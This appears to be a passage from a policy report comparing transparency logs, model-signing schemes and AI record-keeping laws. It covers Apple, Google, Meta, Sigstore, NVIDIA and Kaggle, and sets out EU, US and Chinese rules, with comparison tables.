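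At a conference later in June, Apple's head of security engineering, Ivan Krstić, presented a four-level scale for cloud AI services. As Converge Digest describes it, services at level 0 rely mainly on company policy. Level 1 adds sealed, auditable systems with tamper-resistant logs. Level 2 adds public verification and measures against targeting a single user, and level 3 adds defences against hardware tampering and attacks that infer secrets from a machine's physical behaviour. Buyers could use the scale to question a vendor, but Apple wrote it, and the top level closely matches what Apple advertises for PCC.

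### Changes that the hashes miss

In May 2026 a flaw in PCC became public. According to MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026), the flaw's entry in the standard catalogue of software flaws, an attacker in a privileged network position might have been able to leak sensitive information, and Apple had fixed the problem. Apple paid Drinor Selmanaj, the researcher who found the flaw, $150,000 (Amir, 2026, *Apple Pays Sentry Founder $150,000 for Private Cloud Compute Vulnerability*).

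The Space Lab's *Apple Private Cloud Compute Flaw Let a Researcher Write Files as Root* (2026) describes how Selmanaj used a specially made archive to write files onto a server while it was starting up. One was a settings file that made the server send some of its records to a machine he controlled. The records showed the timing and length of requests but not the text of prompts. He worked on the simulated server that Apple provides for research, and nobody has reported an attack on live servers.

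By this account, the altered server's attestation matched a clean server's in every part he could inspect. The Space Lab is a small outlet, and the official record doesn't cover this point. If the account is right, the log was accurate throughout, but a phone that checked it would have accepted the altered server because the programs still had the logged hashes. A file outside the measurements had changed what they did. The episode is also evidence of Apple's openness, since Selmanaj found the flaw in an environment that Apple had built for outsiders.

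*A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) notes that attestation doesn't rule out flaws already in the software when its developer logs it. Somebody still has to examine the software. Apple has commissioned an independent audit of PCC, but it covers the controls on how Apple sets up the servers, not the contents of the log.

### Comparable services at Google and Meta

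Google introduced Private AI Compute in November 2025. In *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025), Google commits to publishing a hash of each server application in a ledger before the application handles any traffic. But the user's phone doesn't use the ledger to decide whether to send its data.

In *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025) reviewed the system for the security firm NCC Group, at Google's request. They explain that the phone trusts a public key built into its software. One Google service holds the matching private key and uses it only for servers that another Google service, Borg Prime, has approved after checking their attestations. Google's services, not the user's device, therefore refuse unapproved servers.

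Google as an organisation could therefore have Borg Prime approve a modified server that copied prompts elsewhere, and phones would accept it. Anderson and colleagues regard this power as unavoidable because a chip has to work on readable data and Google designs the chips. Encryption that hides data even from the chip can so far handle only simple tasks, such as computing a digital signature. They conclude that Google's design protects users well against rogue employees.

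This argument explains why users must trust whoever makes the chip, but it doesn't rule out having a phone also compare the server's software with a public log, as an iPhone does. That check would force Google to leave evidence if it changed the software, though it wouldn't protect users from a dishonest chipmaker.

The review also shows that a published log can be hard to use. Ten consultants spent 100 working days on the whole system but didn't examine the log exhaustively. At that time, only Google and auditors it gave internal access could verify whether someone had compromised a component. The written procedure didn't explain how to recognise Google's genuine signing keys, so software an attacker had signed with another key could have passed.

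Anderson and colleagues also couldn't readily tell whether some programs depended on settings the log doesn't cover. Selmanaj reportedly exploited this kind of gap at Apple. Google told them its audit method was still developing. It plans to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence and confirm that the evidence includes only software Google has endorsed for this purpose.

Meta's Private Processing system, which runs AI features on WhatsApp messages in the cloud, appears to be closer to Apple's design. According to sysdesign-wiki, a website of engineering notes that quotes Meta, the client checks the server's measurements against a "third-party ledger" and connects only if they pass. Meta has also promised to make the server software available to researchers.

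If this is how the system works, Meta has both the user-side refusal that Google lacks and the outside log holder that Apple lacks. But the evidence is Meta's own claim, reported secondhand. The quoted passages don't name the third party or show how independent it is or whether the public can read its ledger.

A small company can also use a log that somebody else runs. Tinfoil (2025), a start-up that sells private AI services, describes using GitHub, a site for sharing code, to compile its published software. GitHub signs an entry naming the exact version and tools, and the entry goes into the public log of Sigstore, an open-source project for signing software. Tinfoil couldn't quietly remove an entry without Sigstore's help. Its customers still have to trust GitHub to compile the code faithfully, but Tinfoil was working on a way for others to repeat the compilation and compare the results.

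### Signing a model file

Many AI models are files that people download from websites called model hubs. Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that the supply chain for these models has serious weaknesses, some of which attackers have already exploited. An attacker might replace a model with malware, or a developer might train one with a vulnerable version of a software framework or on poisoned or restricted data. Meiklejohn and colleagues propose using Sigstore so that publishers can sign their models and prove facts about the training data. One of the six authors, Mihai Maruseac, also leads the main project for signing models, so the paper is partly a case for his own work.

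That project belongs to the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced its first stable release on 4 April 2025. The software lists a hash for every file in the model, including the weights and settings files, and signs the list. A user who downloads the model can recompute the hashes and check the signature.

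The publisher can sign a model with an ordinary key, a certificate it made itself or Sigstore. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends using Sigstore by default. The publisher's training system proves its identity through a login service and receives a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model. The signature and certificate then go into a public transparency log called Rekor, and the publisher distributes the model with a proof of inclusion. That proof lets users check the signature years after the certificate has expired.

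The log is mainly meant to catch insiders. An employee could sign a tampered model with the company's ordinary key. Customers who checked the signature would see nothing wrong, and the company might have no record of the signing. If customers insist on a proof of inclusion, the employee has to put the signature in Rekor, where a colleague who searches for the company's name can find the unapproved release.

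Rekor's command-line tool makes it easy to search the log by email address, public key or file hash, according to its help text, which Anderson and colleagues reproduce. Like site owners in CT, publishers can check the log for entries made in their name, and are responsible for doing so. Searches may also reveal which employee signed a model and when, so a company might prefer to sign under the identity of its training system.

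### Which adopters log their signatures

NVIDIA signs its models but doesn't appear to record the signatures in a public log. *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed every model it publishes in its NGC Catalog since March 2025. NVIDIA instructs users to download the model, the signature and its public certificate, then run the OpenSSF tool. The instructions don't mention a public log, although the signing format can work with Sigstore.

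The certificate in those instructions is hosted at the catalogue's own address. An intruder who controlled the catalogue could replace the model, signature and certificate together, and a first-time customer's check would still succeed. A customer who had kept an earlier copy of the certificate would notice the change. With a log, NVIDIA could find false signatures made in its name.

NVIDIA also signs models that other companies trained. Its example of a signed entry is a 131-gigabyte version of Meta's Llama 3.1. The signature shows that a customer has the file NVIDIA published, but customers have to trust NVIDIA that the file matches what Meta released.

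OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes an experiment at Kaggle, a model hub that Google owns. In the experiment, Kaggle signs each model automatically during upload, using the uploader's account as the identity, and records every signing in Sigstore's transparency log. Users can check the signature themselves or rely on the status that Kaggle displays.

Automatic signing saves publishers work, but it shows only who uploaded a file. If somebody alters a model between training and upload, Kaggle signs the altered version. Someone who steals a publisher's account also gets a valid signature, but leaves a log entry that the real owner can find. Maruseac advises signing a model when training ends and verifying it at every use. Neither hub requires users to check a signature before running a model.

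### Safety tests and release decisions

A model that solves 26 of 40 hacking tasks can carry the same kind of valid signature as a harmless one, and so can a model trained on poisoned data. An AI bill of materials might help an investigator trace that data, but the Sigstore project describes extending its signatures to datasets as future work.

Apple's log has a similar limit. Researchers can use it to see which software handles a user's data, which bears on privacy, and the research tools let them run that software with demonstration models. They can't learn from either how the AI model behind Apple's features behaves. A signed model file does give testers a hash to tie their results to, and Tang wants them to have one for every released model.

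None of the logs described above records evaluation results or decisions to release a model. Apple, Google and NVIDIA describe their logs and signatures as protection for users' data or for software, and Meta does the same in the passages quoted. A frontier developer could be logging its tests or safety decisions privately, but outsiders can't get assurance from a log they don't know exists.

A developer could use Sigstore to sign the file containing its system card, or a salted commitment to a test plan or an internal approval, and have a public, dated entry the same day, so technology isn't the main obstacle. Developers may hold back partly because they would then have to explain later changes. Logging server software carries much less risk of embarrassment, because a new hash usually just means an update.

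### Scores and status

| Feature | Apple | Google | WhatsApp, by Meta's account | Kaggle experiment | NVIDIA catalogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provable append-only history | Yes | Partly: published ledger, hard for outsiders to check | Unclear | Yes | No log described |
| Public reading | Yes, with software up to 90 days later | Partly: hashes only | Unclear | Yes | No log described |
| Operators independent of the party being recorded | No | No | Yes, but unnamed | Yes, one operator | No log described |
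| A receipt on submission | Of little use, since Apple would issue it to itself | Not described | Not described | Yes, a proof of inclusion | No |
| Someone who refuses what is not logged | Yes, the user's device | Partly: Google's own servers check attestation | Yes, the app | No | No |
| Monitors with a reason to look | Partly: researchers seeking rewards | Partly: auditors whom Google admits | Partly: researchers | Yes, publishers searching for their own names | No |
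| A narrow standard record | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, a signed list of hashes |
| Status | Developer practice | Developer practice | Developer practice | Prototype | Developer practice |

The OpenSSF signing software is stable and free, and publishers choose whether to use it. Apple's check is also voluntary. Apple could remove it from the iPhone in a software update, although researchers who follow the published code might notice.

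## What laws and draft rules require

Apple can discontinue its log at any time. A record that must continue even if the company no longer wants to keep it needs a law behind it, and legislators in Europe, the United States and China have passed several such laws since 2022. These laws can be compared by what a company must record or register, who keeps the record, who may read it, how long it is kept, and whether an outsider could tell if somebody had changed it.

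As of December 2026, no major AI law requires a transparency log. Most require files that stay with the company. The EU and China have also set up official lists that share a few features with CT.

### The EU's logging duty

The AI Act, the EU's main AI law, sets strict requirements for "high-risk" systems. These include systems used for purposes such as recruitment, credit scoring and policing (Annex III), and AI in products that already need safety checks, such as medical devices and lifts (Annex I). The company that develops or sells a system is its provider, and an organisation that uses one is a deployer.

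Under Article 12 of the EU AI Act, high-risk systems "shall technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime (European Commission, *Article 12*). The logs must help people notice when a system becomes risky or changes substantially, and help the provider and deployer monitor it in use. appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping*, a guide for engineers, notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on which data to record.

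Only systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data have a minimum list of what their logs must record. If police use such a system at a railway station and detain a man it wrongly matched, the log must show when the search started and ended, which reference database the system used, the image that produced the match, and who verified the match. It doesn't need to include images of passers-by who didn't match. This protects their privacy, but means nobody can use the log to work out how many wanted people the system missed.

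*Article 19*, as reprinted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires providers to keep the logs, "to the extent such logs are under their control", for a period that suits the system's purpose and lasts at least six months. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers. If the man sues in December, seven months after his arrest, the provider and deployer may both already have deleted the evidence. He could argue that six months is too short for policing, since the period has to suit the purpose, but only after the logs had been deleted.

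Other periods in the Act are much longer. Providers must keep a system's technical documentation for ten years, and the EU's AI Office, which supervises some AI systems directly, can impose fines for up to five years after an infringement. The Office could therefore open a case about an event whose logs the provider had lawfully deleted four years earlier.

A deployer that leaves logging to a supplier also risks losing access to the logs. Flux Point Studios (2026) sells record-keeping software, so it has an interest in raising this risk, but its warning that an AI system often outlives the supplier's logging contract is sound.

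### Whether Article 12 demands tamper evidence

Vendors often present tamper-evident logging as the way to comply with Article 12. TensorTrail's *EU AI Act Article 12*, for example, describes meeting the article with "immutable audit traces", hash chains and Merkle roots. Its summary of the legal requirement mentions none of these, but a hurried buyer could mistake the product's features for what the law requires.

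Articles 12 and 19 of the EU AI Act don't require providers to detect alterations to their logs, publish a hash of them, or give a copy to anyone outside the organization. A provider could keep its logs in an ordinary database that its own staff can edit and still comply with the wording of both articles.

There are two better arguments for the vendors' view. One relies on the AI Act's cybersecurity rules. Under the 2026 amendments, a high-risk system that meets the security requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act, another EU law, also counts as meeting those rules. The Cyber Resilience Act requires products to protect stored data against changes the user hasn't authorised. That could well cover logs, but it guards against intruders, and a company can still authorise changes to its own data.

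The other argument is that Article 12's purpose implies tamper evidence. The article asks for a level of "traceability" that suits the system, and a court might decide that a log anyone can rewrite doesn't provide this. But EU legislators knew how to ask for tamper evidence explicitly, and Article 12 contains no similar requirement. In April 2024, two months before they adopted the AI Act, they revised the EU's rules on electronic identity and created a category of "qualified electronic ledger". Such a ledger must record data so that "any subsequent change to the data is immediately detectable", and an approved outside provider must run it.

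The claim therefore misdescribes the law, but tamper-evident logs can still be useful. They could help a provider accused of editing its records defend itself, as long as someone else had stored the hashes.

### Postponed dates and unfinished standards

Article 12 was due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved that date to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. Guides written before July 2026, such as the developer post *EU AI Act Article 12 takes effect August 2* (2026), often give the old date.

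The rules are more lenient for systems already on the market when the logging duty takes effect. If a company puts a recruitment tool on the market in November 2027 and never significantly changes its design, the duty may never apply to it. Companies therefore have some incentive to release systems early and put off significant redesigns. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

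The European Union cited delays in technical standards as one reason for the postponement. A provider that follows an approved European standard is presumed to meet the matching legal requirement. Two draft standards cover logging in AI systems. ISO/IEC 24970 is international, and prEN 18229-1 is European and also covers transparency and human oversight. According to the same developer post, no ISO standard on the subject was final in May 2026. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the new dates are fixed, so the duty will apply even if the standards are late again.

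A standard could still lead providers to adopt tamper evidence even without a legal requirement. If the final text recommended it, many would do so to gain the presumption of conformity. They could also comply in some other way, because these standards are voluntary.

### The EU database

The Act also creates a public register. Under the European Commission's *Article 49*, a provider must register itself and its Annex III system before putting the system on the market. Public authorities must register their use of such systems. Each entry includes the names of the provider and product, the product's purpose and whether it is still on sale, but not test results.

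The European Commission's *Article 71* makes the Commission the database's controller, while providers enter the data. Most of the information must be "accessible and publicly available in a user-friendly manner", and it should be machine-readable. There are three main exceptions:

- Systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go into a section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can read.
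- Systems for critical infrastructure, such as water and electricity supply, go into national registers.
- Entries about tests in real-world conditions are open only to authorities, unless the provider agrees to publish them.

The police system at the railway station would therefore be in the closed section, and the man it misidentified couldn't look it up.

Providers can also decide that a system on the Annex III list isn't high-risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. They must still register it. The Commission proposed dropping this duty, but legislators rejected the change, according to the law firm Cooley. The Omnibus did delete two fields from the registration form, including a short summary of why the provider considered the system exempt. The public can now see which exemption a provider claims but not its reasons. The provider must still write the reasons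 down, and authorities can ask for them.

That deletion removes the field most likely to give an outsider something to dispute. A rejected job applicant who found the screening tool in the database could have used that field to compare the provider's reasoning with her own experience.

It isn't clear that anyone has to register yet. The unofficial reference site artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the postponed dates on its *Article 12* page but 2 August 2026 on its *Article 49* page. *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026), from the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a think tank, explains that the Omnibus left the Act's general start date alone except for provisions with dates of their own. The registration rules kept the general date, but legislators postponed the rules that decide which systems are high-risk, so a provider can argue that it has nothing to register until December 2027. The European Commission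 has published a *Frequently Asked Questions* page for what appears to be a test version of the database.

From December 2027, the register will have a rule similar to Chrome's refusal of unlogged certificates. Under Article 26, if a high-risk system that a public authority plans to use isn't in the database, the authority "shall not use that system". A city that wants software to rank housing applicants would have to check the database first. Private companies have no such duty, and the check covers only a product's name, as with the portal that McKernon and colleagues proposed.

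The database has no provable history of changes. Providers must keep their entries up to date, but neither article requires the Commission to preserve old versions, so a visitor might see only a corrected entry.

Outsiders could partly fix this, because the data is public and machine-readable. A university or campaign group could download the open section every night and publish a hash of it. If several did so independently, their matching copies would be good evidence of what a provider had originally claimed. Article 71 does not prevent the Commission from publishing a daily hash itself.

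### Records of general-purpose models

Different rules cover general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Providers of these models have had to keep technical documentation since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine them since 2 August 2026. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the AI Office can request documentation, run its own evaluations and demand corrective steps.

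A provider must also notify the Commission within two weeks when a model meets the Act's test for "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model meets it if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. This requirement is the nearest thing in EU law to the registry that Hadfield and her co-authors wanted, and its threshold is ten times lower than the one in their example. The only public part is a list of these models, which the Commission must publish.

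The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, sets out which records companies should keep. Signing is voluntary, and signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the Act. They must keep a standard documentation form for each model, including previous versions, for ten years after release. Signatories with the most capable models must also record the "key decisions" in their assessment of severe risks and show them to the AI Office on request. They don't have to collect these records in one place until the AI Office asks for them.

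This is the closest any law or official code comes to the safety decision record. Signatories also agree that the documented information will be "protected from unintended alterations". A backup could meet that commitment by protecting against a clerk who overwrites a file by mistake. The commitment does not extend to intended alterations, such as the one made by the executive who was in charge of the files and raised a threshold from 15 to 20 after an attack.

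The AI Office therefore has to trust the documents' dates. Lying to it is an offence with large fines, so most companies will probably send genuine files. But the fines deter lying only if the AI Office has some way to detect it, such as a whistleblower or a second copy of the files.

### California, New York and Illinois

American state laws on frontier developers mostly require them to publish their safety policies. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a plan for federal legislation from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, counts three states with such laws.

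California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. It covers models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must:

- publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year;
- publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification;
- publish a report with each new frontier model that summarises their assessments of catastrophic risk;
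- send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally;
- report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger.

Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but they must keep the unredacted text for five years. The public can't request the confidential reports that go to the state.

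If the executive's threshold had been in the published framework, the rule about changes would have exposed his edit, because rivals and journalists would have had copies of the old version. The rule gives less protection to the verdict on a particular model, because the company publishes only a summary of its assessments, and the five-year rule doesn't stop somebody from replacing the unredacted original with a more favorable version. Publishing a salted commitment to each unredacted document alongside the redacted one would make such a replacement detectable with very little extra work.

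SB 53 also protects employees who report serious dangers. This is its best defence against omission, because an employee may know about a test that was never documented. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

Two other California bills concern those who check AI developers. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the state approve private bodies to certify developers, and certified developers would have gained some protection in lawsuits. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency, which would publish a list of them and accept complaints. The list would not cover AI models or the records an auditor had examined. Both bills had to pass by 31 August 2026, the last day for ordinary bills in the legislature's two-year session, or lapse.

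New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and developers have had to register with the state since November 2026, according to WXXI News's *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce* (2026). The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 required developers to keep records of their safety tests for as long as a model was in use plus five years, in enough detail for a third party to repeat the tests. Later amendments brought the act closer to California's law, so developers should check the final text before relying on that clause. The clause is worth copying whether or not it survived, because an outsider who can repeat a test can find out whether the recorded score was true, which a hash cannot show.

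Illinois's SB 315 adds annual audits. The auditor serves as a monitor that is required to inspect, a role California's law doesn't provide. A company could still alter its records undetected between audits unless it regularly sent the auditor hashes of them.

### Federal duties, past and proposed

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to give the federal government information "on an ongoing basis" about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including how they protected the models' weights and how the models performed in safety tests. The threshold was 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological data. The Commerce Department then proposed quarterly reports, which McKernon and colleagues thought too burdensome. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the department had finished the rule. The reports would have been confidential,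 and the scheme had no way to detect later changes to them.

In September 2026 Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord on advanced AI. The companies accepted internal controls, an outside auditor and oversight by a board committee, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. The auditor would have records to read, but a company could hold all of them itself and choose to stop complying.

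ARI also claims that the administration "is regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". If so, Washington already has someone who can refuse a release, which most AI proposals lack, but there is no public record that would let others check whether companies are treated alike.

Several federal proposals would write such powers into law. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would bar developers from releasing advanced systems unless they took part in a government testing programme. The bill lapses if Congress doesn't pass it before its current term ends in January 2027.

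ARI's blueprint covers records in more detail. It would apply to developers that have trained or started training a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. They would file their safety frameworks with a regulator, which would publish them all in one catalogue. Every quarter they would file confidential figures on how far AI was automating their own research, such as the share of computing power devoted to autonomous work and the proportion of AI output that humans had reviewed. They would have to report a significant change within four business days.

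Developers would have to keep the internal records that support these filings, and would face penalties for failing to do so or for lying. Government examiners could inspect the records. Fees for any private auditors would go through a regulator-run fund, so that auditors wouldn't depend on the companies they examine. The published plan contains no retention period and no mention of tamper evidence.

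One of the blueprint's rules needs a record of when filings change, because it would spare a developer from punishment for errors that the developer finds and corrects in good faith. Whether a correction was made in good faith may depend on whether the developer changed the figure before or after it learned that examiners were coming. If the regulator returned a signed receipt for each filing and kept both versions, the order of events would be easy to prove. The blueprint remains an idea, and its authors say their support for any bill will depend on its wording.

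### China's filing system

China has run a registry of algorithms since March 2022. The rules cover recommendation services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, such as news feeds and short-video apps. Within ten working days of launch, a company must file its name, the type of algorithm, the field of use, a self-assessment of the algorithm and a text for publication. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, checks the filing, issues a number and adds the algorithm to a public list. The company must display the number on its website or app and report any change within ten working days.

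The first list, in August 2022, had 30 entries, including algorithms from Taobao, Douyin and WeChat. The public could read a short description of how each algorithm worked and what it was for. The regulator kept the self-assessment reports private.

Under stricter measures for generative AI that took effect in August 2023, companies whose services could influence the public must also pass a security assessment. A February 2024 technical standard indicates what the file contains. The company draws at least 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 or more, and human reviewers must find at least 90 per cent of the answers acceptable. Much of the assessment concerns political and social content, so it measures something quite different from the hacking tests in a frontier developer's system card.

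The public list of generative AI services mostly gives each service's name, company, location, and filing date or number. It had 302 entries at the end of 2024. Companies that build an app on someone else's filed model register with a local office and must display the model's name and filing number.

The number looks like a CT receipt but isn't a signature. Any website could copy it, so a suspicious user has to search the list. The number also doesn't identify a version of the model. A company could retrain the model without changing its name and keep displaying the same number, though under the rules it should report important changes.

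The government can, however, order an unfiled service to stop. The system has an independent keeper, a public list and a party that can block whatever isn't on it, which is more of CT's structure than any American law has. Outsiders have no way to check the regulator's changes to the list, and few people in China could challenge them. Companies keep their everyday records in-house. The Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to keep network logs for at least six months, the same minimum as in the EU.

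### Scores and status

The table uses California's SB 53 to represent the three state laws, all of which require developers to publish a safety framework. Illinois's law would score higher for monitors because of its audits, and New York's registration requirement would give the state a list of developers. The White House accord would score only for monitors, because of its outside auditor.

| Feature | EU logs (Articles 12 and 19) | EU database (Articles 49 and 71) | EU code of practice | California's SB 53 | China's filings | ARI's blueprint |
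|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provable append-only history | No | No | No, though companies keep old versions | No | No | No |
| Public reading | No | Yes, except for policing, migration, infrastructure and live tests | No, apart from summaries | Partly: redacted frameworks and reports | Partly: names and short descriptions | Partly: frameworks and some summaries |
| Operators independent of the party being recorded | No | Yes, the Commission | No | Partly: the state holds some reports | Yes, the regulator | Partly: the regulator holds filings, developers hold the records |
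| A receipt on submission | No | Not described | No | Not described | Partly: a filing number that anyone can copy | Not described |
| Someone who refuses what is not logged | No | Partly: public authorities, from December 2027 | No | No, only fines afterwards | Yes, the government | Partly: emergency orders, not tied to filings |
| Monitors with a reason to look | Partly: deployers and regulators | Partly: applicants, journalists and rivals | Partly: the AI Office, on request | Partly: journalists, rivals and whistleblowers | Partly: the regulator | Yes, government examiners |
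| A narrow standard record | No, except for biometric identification | Yes, fixed fields | Partly: a standard form, with free-form decisions | No | Partly: fixed fields and a written report | Partly: set measures alongside frameworks |
| State in December 2026 | Law, not yet applicable | Law, start of duty unclear | Developer practice, backed by law | Law, in force | Law, in force | Idea |
| Resemblance to CT | None: ordinary record-keeping | Some: public list, outside keeper, limited refusal | None: ordinary record-keeping | Slight: public documents | Some: public list, outside keeper, refusal | Slight: public catalogue and examiners |
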